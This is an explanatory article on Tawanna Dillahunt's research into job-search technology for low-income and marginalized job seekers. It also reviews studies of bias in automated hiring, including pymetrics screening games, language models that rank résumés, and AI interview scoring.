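# Tawanna Dillahunt on automated hiring and designing technology with marginalized job seekers

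## Who is Tawanna Dillahunt, and what has she said about technology and hiring?

Tawanna R. Dillahunt is a professor at Vanderbilt University who studies how people with low incomes and little formal education look for work, and builds job-search software with them. Her field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design systems around that use. She argues that the websites and apps people now need to find a job serve some groups much better than others, and can leave people already shut out of good work further behind. Her argument is relevant to automated hiring because applicants use software to search and apply for jobs, and employers' software then sorts their applications.

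### Career

Dillahunt's curriculum vitae shows that she earned a degree in computer engineering in 2000, worked at Intel as a software engineer until 2007, and then moved to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate in human-computer interaction. Her thesis, finished in 2013, was about social technologies that help people in low-income and rental communities share information about household energy use.

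Dillahunt came to the University of Michigan as a postdoctoral fellow in 2013 and became a full professor there in 2025. Her research subject changed at Michigan, but she kept working with the same groups of people. Her Social Innovations Group studied employment, transport and access to food, mostly in and around Detroit. From 2017 to 2022, the US National Science Foundation gave her about $500,000 to design employment and recruitment tools for underserved job seekers. The group's prototypes include Review-Me, which collects volunteers' comments on a résumé, and DreamGigs, which lists the skills a desired job requires. A later project, Community Tech Workers, provides technical help to small businesses in Detroit. She spent 2023–24 as a visiting professor in urban studies and planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and joined Vanderbilt's new College of Connected Computing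 in fall 2026.

### Where software acts in hiring

Hiring usually involves many small decisions, and software can be used in each of them. In *Help Wanted*, a report for the research group Upturn, Rieke and Bogen (2018) divide the process into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. During sourcing, advertising systems and job boards determine who learns of a vacancy. This stage includes job recommendation, in which software chooses the vacancies or occupations to show a job seeker. During automated screening, software filters, scores or ranks applicants before a human reads their applications, or in place of a human. Some employers then use chatbots, virtual interviews or game-based tests, and some tools forecast the salary a candidate will ask for.

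Employers buy such systems to save time and money. Online applications made it easy to apply for many jobs at once, and recruiters received more applications than they could read. When Rieke and Bogen wrote, a typical US employer took six weeks and spent roughly $4,000 to fill a position. Adoption has spread since then. A University of Washington research group described AI as a standard part of hiring at many companies in the Tech Policy Lab's *Impact of AI on hiring process includes bias, team research finds* (2025).

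Hiring software often automates early rejections, by not showing a job advertisement to some people or by marking an application as below the minimum, but it seldom decides whom to hire. People who were never shown the advertisement don't receive a rejection letter that they could contest.

A hiring system can learn bias from its data. Suppose an employer picks out the workers it considers its best, and a vendor trains a model to score applicants by the features those workers share. If managers rated men too generously, the model will predict that men perform better. One résumé-screening company found that its model treated the name "Jared" and having played high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. Removing race and gender from the data does not fix the problem, because other facts can correlate with them. An employer that wanted workers to stay longer found that the best predictor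 was how far they lived from work, which correlated strongly with race.

Rieke and Bogen warn that a predictive hiring tool will be biased unless someone works to prevent it. They think that some tools, under close oversight, might improve on unaided human judgment, which has its own long history of prejudice, and they do not conclude that employers should go back to it.

### Her argument about digital tools

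Dillahunt approaches hiring from the applicant's side. *The Promises and Perils of Technology for Marginalized Job Seekers* (Dillahunt, Lu and Branche-Wilson, January 2021), a policy brief for the University of Michigan's Poverty Solutions initiative, draws together several of her group's studies. It defines marginalized job seekers as people from groups that are disproportionately unemployed or underemployed. In November 2020, the US unemployment rate was 6.7% overall, but 10.3% for Black adults and 8.4% for Latino adults.

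Digital employment tools are the websites and applications people use to find, prepare for or apply for work. According to the brief, they are less open to everyone than they appear, partly because people of color and people on low incomes are more often offline. Black households in Detroit were twice as likely as white households to have no home internet subscription, and the pandemic restricted the public spaces where people could otherwise have worked on a résumé or looked for vacancies.

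Searching for a job online takes skill as well as internet access. In an interview study of 15 low-income job seekers in Detroit, eight had limited knowledge of computers and other digital devices. Participants also complained of junk information and scam listings. People returning from prison had a harder time. Friends and relatives showed them how to use a smartphone for daily tasks or entertainment, but rarely how to use one to look for work. Researchers who piloted a digital literacy course for this group had to include typing, uploading documents and avoiding spam.

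The brief also counts limited social networks among the most important barriers. Many of the Detroit participants could find vacancies online, but they lacked someone who could help turn a vacancy into a job or tell them why an employer had not replied. Only the few with a useful contact got a job. One woman had a brother who interviewed candidates at his workplace and could advise her on what to say. LinkedIn is meant to supply such contacts, but it is most helpful to people who already have professional connections, and few participants used it. The brief suggests that segregation may explain part of this, because the better-paying jobs around Detroit, and the people who know about them, are disproportionately in white communities outside the city.

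The argument's remaining premise is about which users designers had in mind. Dillahunt, Lam and colleagues (2018) had already observed in *Designing Future Employment Applications for Underserved Job Seekers* that employment technologies often suit highly educated, high-income and white-collar users. Putnam, Dillahunt and Glosser give examples in *New Directions in Employment and Training Research and Evaluation*, a December 2021 white paper for the US Administration for Children and Families. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, required a credit card to open an account. Company websites may require a file format that an applicant has no software to create. A networking site advertised as a place for "professionals" may put off people in low-wage work. Putnam, Dillahunt and Glosser attribute these problems to top-down design, in which an agency or company builds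 a tool around its own needs, such as collecting applications.

Given these premises, the gap can widen in two ways. A tool may speed up the search for people who have a home internet connection, practice and contacts while doing little for everyone else, which widens the gap without leaving anyone worse off. A tool may also remove opportunities that job seekers used to have. According to the brief, as recruiting moves online, they have fewer chances to meet recruiters and each other in person, which is how people without contacts might have made some. The Detroit interviews make both mechanisms plausible, but there are too few of them to show how much of the difference in employment either one causes.

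Dillahunt's wording has grown firmer over the years. The abstract of a January 2019 talk, in EAAMO's *Designing and Envisioning Digital Tools for Low-resource Job Seekers*, says that the benefits of employment tools are unequally distributed. An abstract dated 19 February 2021, from the CMU Human-Computer Interaction Institute (2021), says the technologies "could reinforce social inequalities". The December 2021 white paper is about as cautious, using the word "might". Her group had meanwhile surveyed US job seekers about the online platforms they used. The abstract for her 15 November 2023 seminar at the University of Toronto, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Empowering marginalized job seekers* (2023), goes further, saying that the technologies could deepen the marginalization of vulnerable people and "often do".

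The Toronto abstract also shows her interests moving beyond the job search. She describes her current work as trying to reimagine employment through entrepreneurship, community digital literacy and resource sharing, for instance in timebanks, where members exchange hours of help instead of money.

### What the 2021 brief found and recommended

The brief examines three kinds of newer platforms that might have offered a way around these barriers, with mostly discouraging results. Researchers helped 13 low-income residents of parts of Detroit with poor transport to use Uber, and found that cost, payment rules and low digital literacy made the service inaccessible to some. Uber required a smartphone and a payment method other than cash, but an estimated 24% of the city's residents used cash rather than a bank account. Those who rode sometimes got job leads from their drivers.

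Free online courses did little better at helping people find work. None of the 22 learners the team interviewed said a course had helped them move to a new job, although many of those already employed reported tangible benefits. The courses also reached few of the people they seemed most likely to help. Among more than 42,000 students, only 9% said they could not afford a formal education, while 37% already had a bachelor's degree.

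The evidence on gig work comes from a correspondence audit and is the closest to hiring decisions themselves. In such an audit, researchers send employers applications that differ in a chosen respect and count the callbacks, or invitations to the next step. Here they used the job site Indeed and résumés without a college degree, some with a gap in employment and others with experience as a ridesharing driver. They found no evidence that driving brought more callbacks than a gap did, and some evidence that it brought slightly fewer for women. Because the audit counted only callbacks, it doesn't show whether a recruiter or a program passed over a résumé.

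Most of the brief's recommendations address job seekers' lack of feedback, skills and contacts. Employment platforms could encourage users to think about long-term goals, point out the skills they lack and show where to learn them. They could let users connect their social media accounts to find contacts who might help. They could also show job seekers anonymized applications from people whom employers had invited to interview, to compare with their own. For policymakers and nonprofit organizations, the brief proposes more money for community programs with mentors or life coaches, services that help job seekers build networks with one another, and low-cost training that does not depend on reliable internet access. It also suggests putting public kiosks in places such as barbershops, where people without a smartphone could call a ride and pay in cash.

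Nothing on this list addresses automated screening. Two years earlier, Rieke and Bogen had asked employers to disclose the predictive tools they use and vendors to open those tools to independent auditing, but the brief includes neither recommendation. Its proposal on anonymized applications comes closest, since it would give rejected applicants some idea of what information had reached the reviewer, whether that was a person or a program.

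The December 2021 white paper is more explicit than the brief about the limits of such tools. Putnam and colleagues write that a well-designed tool may serve job seekers' social and personal needs, but that societal needs, such as better public transport or stronger enforcement of antidiscrimination law, probably call for broader policy. They also acknowledge that no one had yet rigorously tested digital employment tools designed with low-income job seekers on a large scale, and they recommend randomized trials.

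### What she has said about algorithms

Dillahunt has said little directly about résumé screening, and she has made no argument about how such software scores or rejects people. The white paper mentions artificial intelligence in recruitment once, in a list of developments that have changed the nature of work, alongside online marketplaces and gig jobs. The Toronto abstract refers to information and communication technologies as a whole. *Implications for Supporting Marginalized Job Seekers* (Dillahunt, Garvin and colleagues, October 2021) opens with the expectation that rapid technological change will limit decent work for millions of people and hit marginalized job seekers hardest. That claim is about the supply of good jobs and doesn't depend on whether employers automate screening.

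In August 2020 she also sat on a panel about an inclusive future of work at an online Microsoft symposium, with Stuart Duff of the consultancy Pearn Kandola, Melissa Gregg of Intel and her Michigan colleague Oliver Haimson. Microsoft's page for *A Conversation About An Inclusive Future of Work* lists the speakers but not their arguments, so it doesn't show whether she took a position on hiring software.

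Dillahunt made her most direct comments on AI at a workshop on AI risk on 11 June 2024. According to the proceedings, the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), she urged developers to involve people with little power early, and to share decisions with them from the outset instead of asking for their views after the key choices. She said early involvement makes developers much more likely to anticipate harms and deal with them before release. She also asked what guardrails would respect the boundaries of workers and users. These points could apply to a screening system, but in the proceedings she does not single out hiring.

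No title on Dillahunt's publication list names résumé-screening software, although her website says her team has researched "the discriminatory practices of online recruitment". The nearest studies concern how employers behave. One is the gig-work audit. Another, *Uncovering the Promises and Challenges of Social Media Use* (Lu and Dillahunt, 2021), found that employers use Facebook to reach large pools of low-wage job seekers and pick up indirect signals about a person's commitment and readiness for work. It warns of an imbalance of power between employers and job seekers. The judgments it describes are made by employers using a platform, not by a model ranking applicants.

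She has worked on algorithmic and data-driven systems in other settings. Her CV lists a 2015 paper on filter bubbles in Google and Bing, studies of classroom surveillance software and of police surveillance technology in Detroit, and a $60,000 Google award from 2023 for a project in which communities anticipate the effects of AI.

Her claim about digital tools and the claim that screening algorithms discriminate therefore need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other. Even if a model were fair, some applicants would still be unable to upload a résumé. A model that has learned from an employer's skewed decisions could discriminate even against applicants with a fast connection and a polished résumé. The two problems can also compound each other. Rieke and Bogen note that people with limited internet access or skills may struggle with an online job platform, which can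 in turn affect how the system judges their suitability.

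## Do online job platforms and hiring algorithms deepen disadvantage?

Dillahunt's own figures cover online job platforms, not hiring algorithms. Her interviews in Detroit suggested that people with more money and education benefit more from searching for work online, but each study covered a small group in one region. In spring 2020 her team looked for the same pattern across the United States.

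### The survey of 768 job seekers

For *Examining the Use of Online Platforms for Employment* (2021), Dillahunt, Israni and colleagues surveyed 768 US job seekers between 28 April and 10 May 2020. They recruited through Qualtrics's online survey panel and set quotas of at least 250 people with incomes below $30,000 and 250 with incomes above $75,000. Respondents had to be adults who were not students and had used social media in their current job search. Almost half of the final sample earned less than $30,000, and about two-thirds were unemployed.

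Respondents reported how often they had used ten online platforms for tasks such as exploring careers, applying for jobs and getting referrals. People with higher incomes and more education used nearly all of them more often, including LinkedIn, CareerBuilder, company websites, question-and-answer sites such as Glassdoor and Reddit, and general social media such as Facebook. With other characteristics held equal, each additional $10,000 of income was associated with about 0.4 more uses of LinkedIn a month.

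Indeed was the exception, as its use did not vary significantly with income, education, gender, race, age or region. Lower-income respondents used it more than any other site. Dillahunt and colleagues suspect this is partly because Indeed markets itself to everyone, while LinkedIn markets itself to professionals, but the survey could not show why people chose one site over another.

The team also asked respondents to rate their agreement with 11 statements about how they searched, using a five-point scale, and scored each person on three search styles. A focused search aims at particular goals, an exploratory search is broad and open to different possibilities, and a haphazard search has no clear plan. Each additional point on the exploratory scale was associated with 61.0% higher odds of at least one callback, and each additional point on the focused scale with 47.4% higher odds.

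A 47.4% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. Someone with a 50% chance of a callback has odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 47.4% makes them 1.474 to 1, which is a probability of about 60%, not 74%.

Both associations grew with income. The odds ratio is the number by which a person's odds of a callback are multiplied when their search score rises by one point. Each extra $10,000 of income multiplied this ratio by 1.127 for focused search and by 1.079 for exploratory search. If two people's incomes differ by $30,000, the richer person's focused-search ratio is therefore about 1.43 (1.127³) times the poorer person's. Suppose one more point of focus multiplies the poorer person's odds by 1.2. Under the model, it would multiply the richer person's odds by about 1.72. If both started with an even chance of a callback, the poorer person's chance would rise to 55% and the richer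 person's to 63%.

This is the survey's strongest support for Dillahunt's argument, since the same style of search seems to bring more callbacks to people who are already better off. But it doesn't show that platforms cause the difference. The callback model included search styles and demographics, but not which sites people used. Dillahunt and colleagues suggest that question-and-answer sites might be more effective than Indeed or LinkedIn, because people who used question-and-answer sites searched in a more exploratory way, and exploratory searchers got more callbacks. They did not test whether users of those sites got more callbacks. Better-off people may also apply for jobs where employers reply more often, a possibility the team says needs more research.

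The data have other weaknesses. They are self-reported and correlational, and the paper gives the period for counting callbacks as six months in one place and 60 days in another. The team ran many statistical models without correcting for the false positives this produces. Everyone in the sample had joined an online survey panel and had looked for work on social media, so the survey missed most of the people with the least digital access.

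None of the race coefficients in the callback model was statistically significant. The estimated odds of a callback were about 10% lower for Black respondents than for white respondents, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 47% higher, so a large gap remains possible. The survey also did not measure any algorithm. Like the gig-work audit, it cannot show whether software caused a rejection.

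*Digital Engagement, Income Disparities, and Job Seeking in the United States* (Wu, Dong and He, 2026) also links internet use to income and employment, using a long-running survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984. In 2011, 2013 and 2015, people who went online less than daily earned 11% to 20% less than otherwise similar daily users. People who did not use the internet were 13 to 25 percentage points less likely to work the full year. Internet use was much less strongly related to whether people were looking for a job, and differences in education accounted for much of the income gap. People who took up daily use were later 5.8 percentage points more likely to work the full year than similar people who did not, so getting online may help somewhat. A study described in WorkRise's *Job search and matching* found that many people already disadvantaged in the US labor market cannot use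 technology well enough to find and explore job opportunities.

### What employers read into a Facebook application

Between February and July 2019, Lu and Dillahunt interviewed 15 recruiters and managers in southeast Michigan who hired for jobs paying less than $14.50 an hour. Thirteen worked for organizations that already recruited through social media, mainly Facebook. Local employment groups on Facebook let employers reach job seekers directly and let job seekers ask questions before applying, which benefits people without contacts.

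The trouble came from employers' inferences, which applicants would have had no way to know about. Facebook's one-click application built a résumé from the user's personal profile, so a sparse profile produced a sparse résumé. Some employers took the gaps as a lack of interest in the job. One employer treated the question "Do I need to pass a drug screening?" as a sign that the person would fail one. Four said that a LinkedIn profile would make a good impression, although none of the 15 employers interviewed used LinkedIn to fill low-wage jobs.

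None of the employers said they used social media to screen people out, and several made allowances for poor writing or trouble with computers. Lu and Dillahunt acknowledge that the employers may have wanted to look good to the interviewer. Even so, the interviews show how a feature meant to make applying easier can count against the applicant when a human decides.

The paper also states, in one sentence, that data-driven hiring technologies could further disadvantage marginalized job seekers by gender, race and ethnicity. Her claim depends on cited audits by other researchers, and there is now much more such evidence than there was in 2021.

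### When many employers use the same vendor

The largest body of data comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and altruism. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database, and the model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The models rejected about 42% of applications, and a human was unlikely to consider those further.

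As a rule of thumb, US regulators consider a selection process to have an adverse impact, and so to deserve scrutiny, if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Pymetrics passed this test across all jobs combined, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

Bommasani and colleagues argue against using the combined figure because US guidelines apply to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had an adverse impact on them, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and about 15% of applications. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications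 from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. These counts are probably too low, since only about 40% of applicants gave their race.

The models had no access to names or race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that she suspects the way people play the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and a friend pointed out to her that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. If that is right, low income could itself lower a person's score. Nobody has tested this, because the study looked at race and had no measure of applicants' income.

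The other major finding is that the software rejected some people everywhere they applied. When many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, this is called an algorithmic monoculture. Here, the software rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions for all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten for all ten. If four unconnected employers each turned down 42% of applicants at random, about 3% of people would be rejected by all four. The observed rates were higher than chance for every number of applications. One reason is that pymetrics kept a person's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application.

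For comparison, the team reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was about what would be expected by chance. The comparison is limited because the earlier researchers had designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and several good judges would tend to reject the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicant quality and acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection. This limitation doesn't affect the finding of adverse impact.

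When the team ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job. With a more realistic spread of applications, a person would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. Those extra applications are hardest for the people Dillahunt studies, some of whom struggle to upload a single résumé. However, most of the jobs in the data were white-collar, although about one application in eight was for manual labor and moving materials.

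### Language models and the people who follow them

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how language models rank résumés. They used ChatGPT to write work histories for 16 occupations and had human raters check that the candidates were about equally qualified. They added names and memberships in student and ethnic organizations to suggest each candidate's race. Three language models ranked the résumés by how closely each matched a job description. If race had made no difference, white candidates would have made up about half of the top 10%.

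| Comparison | White share of top 10%, high-status jobs | White share of top 10%, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black candidates | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| White and Asian candidates | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| White and Hispanic candidates | 61.0% | 77.0% |

These gaps are large, but they come from a simulation with general-purpose models, not from a product employers had bought. All the candidates were men. Only the résumés of Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates named a racial group in the title of a student organization, so the models may have reacted partly to the explicit mention of race.

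Employers often respond to such findings by saying that a person makes the final decision, a safeguard that Wilson and colleagues tested in their main experiment. The 528 online participants made 1,526 usable decisions, with four minutes each time to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were from another group, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Without AI advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When they saw advice as biased as the language models' rankings, they favored white candidates for high-status jobs 75% of the time, compared with 49% without advice. When the AI recommended only one group for those jobs, participants favored that group about 90% of the time, whether or not it was white.

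Participants who thought the advice was poor still moved toward it. They were not professional recruiters making real hires, and someone who knew the job well might resist the advice more. But the experiment gives little reason to assume a human reviewer will correct a biased ranking.

### What blind and low-vision applicants report

Experiments with race and names miss other ways software can exclude people. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues interviewed 17 blind and low-vision job seekers, ten of them unemployed, between June and September 2024. Many believed that software was rejecting them for missing keywords before any human could consider their circumstances. One feared that an automated screen would discard anyone who said they did not drive, whereas a person might have called them anyway.

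Some participants tried to get past the filters. One pasted job descriptions into a word-cloud generator and put the most frequent words in her cover letter, and another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. Others avoided AI. Participants learned much of this from friends and other blind people, so those without such a network could miss out, much like the Detroit job seekers who had no contacts.

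The interviews cannot show how any screening algorithm behaved, because the participants were guessing at what happened after they applied. But they had direct experience of the tools that job seekers use. LinkedIn's AI writing feature credited one person with programming languages they did not know. A job recommendation system suggested nursing jobs to someone with a degree in social work. One participant said Indeed was hard to use and kept suggesting jobs that would not be accessible. In the 2020 survey, Indeed was the platform whose use varied least between groups, but the survey did not compare people with and without disabilities.

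### Are human recruiters any fairer?

Biased software does not necessarily make hiring worse, because human judgment is also prone to prejudice, as Rieke and Bogen pointed out. In a 2004 experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

The best evidence in favor of automation comes from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), in which Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool separately scored the same 1,019 interviews. The AI gave women and underrepresented racial minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, higher scores than the recruiters did. On shortlists based on the AI's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the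 share of minority candidates was over 7 points higher.

The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting how applicants fared over the next year, judged by whether they found a new job, left unemployment or held a senior position. The recruiters were less consistent, as their scores varied with the time of day and their view of the first answer affected their scores for the rest. The AI read only transcripts, so an applicant's face or voice could not affect its scores.

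This seriously challenges the view that automated selection necessarily hurts disadvantaged groups. But the researchers measured success in the job market, not performance at work, and most Fortune 100 companies use the same interview platform. If other employers screened these applicants with the same tool, its scores might predict who got hired partly because employers used them to decide. The researchers also took the outcomes from LinkedIn profiles, which they found for about 80% of applicants. This method is reasonable for technology workers but would work badly for the low-wage job seekers in Dillahunt's studies, few of whom use LinkedIn.

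The same experiment also found that many applicants dropped out at an earlier stage, when asked to record an interview. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview with no interviewer present, a live online interview, or a control group that only had to confirm their interest. In the control group, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those offered a live interview and 40% of those asked to record one. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but the team found no similar gap by race. Telling applicants that an AI would score them made no significant difference, so the recorded format seems to have put people off more than the algorithm did. An employer that looked only at the scores would see a fairer shortlist but would overlook the applicants who had dropped out.

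To decide between the two cases, researchers would need to randomly assign real applicants for the same jobs to automated or human screening and follow both groups through to hiring and performance at work, counting everyone who gave up along the way. They would also need to advance a random sample of rejected applicants, as Bana advises employers to do, to learn whether the screen was right to reject them. And they would need to record income, education, disability and internet access as well as race and gender. If automated screening passed fewer disadvantaged applicants than human screening did, and those it rejected went on to do the job just as well, the algorithm would be deepening disadvantage. If it passed more of them, and they did well, the case for automation would extend to the people Dillahunt is concerned about.

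## How does she think job-search tools should be designed?

Dillahunt thinks people who struggle to find work should help design the tools meant for them, and that the tools should build on what these people can already do. She aims to help applicants with their résumés, career plans and confidence before an employer's software ranks them. Her tools do not change how that software ranks people.

### Designing with job seekers

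Asset-based design starts from the skills, relationships and resources people already have rather than what they lack. When Dillahunt's team studied transport in Detroit, for instance, they asked how people without a reliable ride were getting around and how technology could support that. Co-design means making a tool with its intended users, who correct each version as developers build it.

Dillahunt now recommends combining co-design with agile development, in which programmers produce a rough version early and improve it in short cycles. In *Building with, not for*, a 2022 lecture for Microsoft, she admits to missteps in designing for job seekers rather than with them, even though her team used user-centered methods. In ordinary user-centered design, designers interview users, build something to meet their needs and test it with them, but the designers usually choose what to build and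 may misjudge what users have or want. The lecture's abstract does not list the missteps, but the reading list includes her first pilot of Review-Me, which some participants could not use without help.

She described the process in *Just Tech*, a 2022 Microsoft Research podcast episode. Researchers and community members first agree on what to make. A developer then builds a prototype of what the job seekers seem to want, and they say whether it is what they asked for. They don't need to write code. Dillahunt said it takes a lot of work before this exchange can begin. She also distinguished the process from community-based participatory research, which may not produce any technology.

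Putnam and colleagues go further and call job seekers "the tool designers", but that is only partly true of Dillahunt's best-known tools. Researchers came up with the initial ideas, and job seekers chose among them and helped correct them.

### Ten ideas for a job-search tool

In a study published in 2018, Dillahunt and colleagues drew ten ideas for job-search tools from earlier research and turned each into a short storyboard. In December 2017, eleven job seekers in southeastern Michigan, none with a four-year degree, read the storyboards in random order, discussed them and ranked them by their own needs. Designers call this method speed dating because participants react quickly to many ideas before anyone spends months building one.

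Participants ranked Review-Me first, followed by SkillsIdentifier, which identifies the skills a person has gained in past jobs, and DreamGigs, which shows a path to a desired job. They preferred practical help that did not depend on having contacts, though the team had expected a stronger preference for tools that connect people, such as an online support group. Participants ranked Vouch for Me, which would collect testimonials from past clients and customers, second to last, and some thought it would discourage people who knew few others.

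MediaTutorial, a tool for building a professional image online, ranked last. One participant saw no use for it in getting a dishwashing job. Yet some employers Lu and Dillahunt interviewed took a sparse Facebook application as a sign that the applicant lacked interest. Job seekers know their own difficulties well, but they can't always see what employers do with their information, so co-design with job seekers alone could miss this kind of problem.

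Adding up everyone's rankings also hid needs that only some participants had. A service to arrange babysitting and transport came third from last, although the three people who had trouble with childcare or transport ranked it fairly high. Anon-Interviews, the idea aimed most directly at discrimination, would have hidden details such as name, age and gender. It did not rank highly overall, but some of the oldest participants favored it. Dillahunt and colleagues say they aimed to learn why people liked or disliked each idea, not to produce a definitive ranking. Even so, her team then developed the three favorites, none of which changes what an employer sees about an applicant's age or race.

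### Review-Me and the problem of keeping participants

A Review-Me user uploads a résumé and names the job they want. Reviewers rate aspects such as formatting, education and fit with the job from one to five stars, and add written comments.

The first pilot, published in 2016, involved 17 job seekers and 15 volunteer reviewers. As Putnam and colleagues recount, most of the job seekers had no digital résumé or had kept their only copy on a USB drive that was lost or stolen. Many had trouble remembering their logins, and some needed one-on-one help. The team then let users upload a photograph of a résumé and gave them direct technical support. The later tools, DreamGigs and SkillsIdentifier, did not require a login.

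Dillahunt and Joey Chiao-Yin Hsiao ran a more ambitious test of the revised tool, which she reports in *Positive Feedback and Self-reflection* (2020). Between November 2018 and July 2019, 131 job seekers signed up. The researchers randomly assigned them to Review-Me, to Interview4, a tool for recording practice interviews, or to a control group with neither. The reviewers were now paid online workers, with student volunteers as backup. Participants used their tool for a month, kept a diary of their job search, and answered the same survey before and after.

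The survey asked how confident people felt about tasks such as completing a good résumé or contacting an employer. It also asked how worthwhile they thought it was to try hard to get a job. Dillahunt took these measures from the theory of planned behavior. According to this theory, people are more likely to intend to do something, and then do it, if they think it worthwhile, feel that others expect it of them and believe they can do it.

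| Group | Assigned | Finished | Confidence, before and after (out of 5) | Attitude, before and after (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review-Me | 50 | 6 | 3.44 → 4.33 | 6.61 → 5.50 |
| Interview4 | 43 | 8 | 3.85 → 4.00 | 5.67 → 6.38 |
| Control | 38 | 9 | 3.85 → 3.94 | 6.11 → 5.44 |

Confidence rose most in the Review-Me group, but only six people in that group finished the study, and two of them did not use the tool during the month. The group also started with the lowest confidence, so its scores had more room to rise. Random assignment no longer guaranteed a fair comparison, because 24% of the control group finished but only 12% of the Review-Me group did. Dillahunt acknowledges that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests and relies mainly on the interviews. Putnam and colleagues' summary wrongly describes all 23 finishers as Review-Me users.

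One woman in the interviews said she had sent out her résumé for four years without a reply. After she revised it using Review-Me, two or three companies quickly asked to interview her. This is the best sign that the tool could affect hiring, but it is one person's account. At the end of the study, 14 of the 23 participants were still unemployed, and one previously unemployed person had found a part-time job. These figures may understate how many participants found work, because some left the study when they got jobs.

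The Review-Me group also put less effort into searching than they had planned, and the interviews suggest this may be because their goals had changed. Five of the six had started thinking about longer-term goals, and two had stopped looking for a job, one to train and the other to start a business. A survey that counts job-search activity would make these two look as though they had lost interest.

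Most of those who dropped out never answered calls or texts to arrange a first session, and nearly 30% of their phone numbers no longer worked. Of all the people the study lost, 71% had no college degree, while 52% of those who stayed had one. The study therefore has the least data on the people Dillahunt most wants to reach. She proposes that future studies ask for relatives' contact details and budget for participants' phone bills.

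### DreamGigs, from a desired job to the next step

DreamGigs is for people who know what work they want but not how to get it. In the final version, the user enters their latest job, a dream job and a ZIP code. The tool lists the knowledge, skills and abilities the dream job requires. The user picks up to three to develop, and the tool suggests other occupations that would build them, with nearby vacancies and volunteer positions.

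*DreamGigs* (Dillahunt and Lu, 2019) describes three rounds of design over five months. Five social workers tested the first version, which took its suggestions from Craigslist. One entered "health care worker" as a dream job, and the results included an advertisement for a "lady for a bachelor party". All five considered the listings untrustworthy. The team switched to vacancies from Indeed and added volunteer positions from VolunteerMatch and the step that suggests intermediate occupations.

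Ten job seekers tried the second version. Some found the long list of skills hard to navigate, two wanted a tutorial, and two asked for opportunities closer to home because of poor transport. The team sorted the list into knowledge, skills and abilities, wrote the tutorial, and replaced the search by city with a search by ZIP code. Five of the ten then returned to test the third version, along with five new job seekers.

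In the podcast, Dillahunt credits job seekers with asking for volunteer work. According to the 2019 paper, though, four of the five social workers recommended it before any job seeker had tried the prototype. A participant in the 2017 study had also mentioned volunteering, so the idea probably had several sources. But professionals made some of the most important corrections, so the tool's design can't be credited to job seekers alone.

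The 15 job seekers who took part were closer to Dillahunt's intended users than those who finished the Review-Me experiment. Ten reported incomes below $15,000, three had been in prison and two were homeless. Dillahunt and Lu interviewed them to see whether the tool gave them a sense of control over their search. A factory technician who hoped to own a business was surprised to see travel agent and lodging manager among her options, because local agencies had pointed her toward production, retail and fast food. Another participant said giving feedback "made me feel important". Twelve of the 15 said they would keep using the tool or take further action.

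The study ended there, so it cannot show how many of them followed through. Dillahunt and Lu note that new information does not guarantee action. They suggest letting users send their results to an employment agency that could hold them to their plans, and introducing users to people who already do the intermediate jobs. The study also did not measure the time volunteering takes. Volunteering may build skills and contacts, but someone living on less than $15,000 a year may not be able to afford many hours of unpaid work.

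### SkillsIdentifier, and what came after

SkillsIdentifier is the most clearly asset-based of the three tools, because it starts from what a person has already done. The user enters up to four past jobs and one target job. For each past job, the tool lists up to three skills that also apply to the target job and places them in a résumé template. The tool gets its information from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

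Dillahunt and Hsiao tested the SkillsIdentifier tool with 20 people in sessions of about half an hour. Fourteen found it useful for preparing résumés, cover letters or interviews, and six discovered skills they had not realized they had. A former childcare provider said the list of skills gave her a sense of accomplishment, since parents had trusted her with their children and nothing had gone wrong.

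Others found the tool rigid or vague. It rejected "German tutor" but accepted "German instructor". Eight people thought the skills were too general, and one pointed out that he could hardly write "active listening" on a résumé. Dillahunt and Hsiao argue that recognizing such skills still helps people see who they are and what else they could do. This may be true, but a phrase that could describe almost anyone is unlikely to help an applicant get past an employer or a keyword filter.

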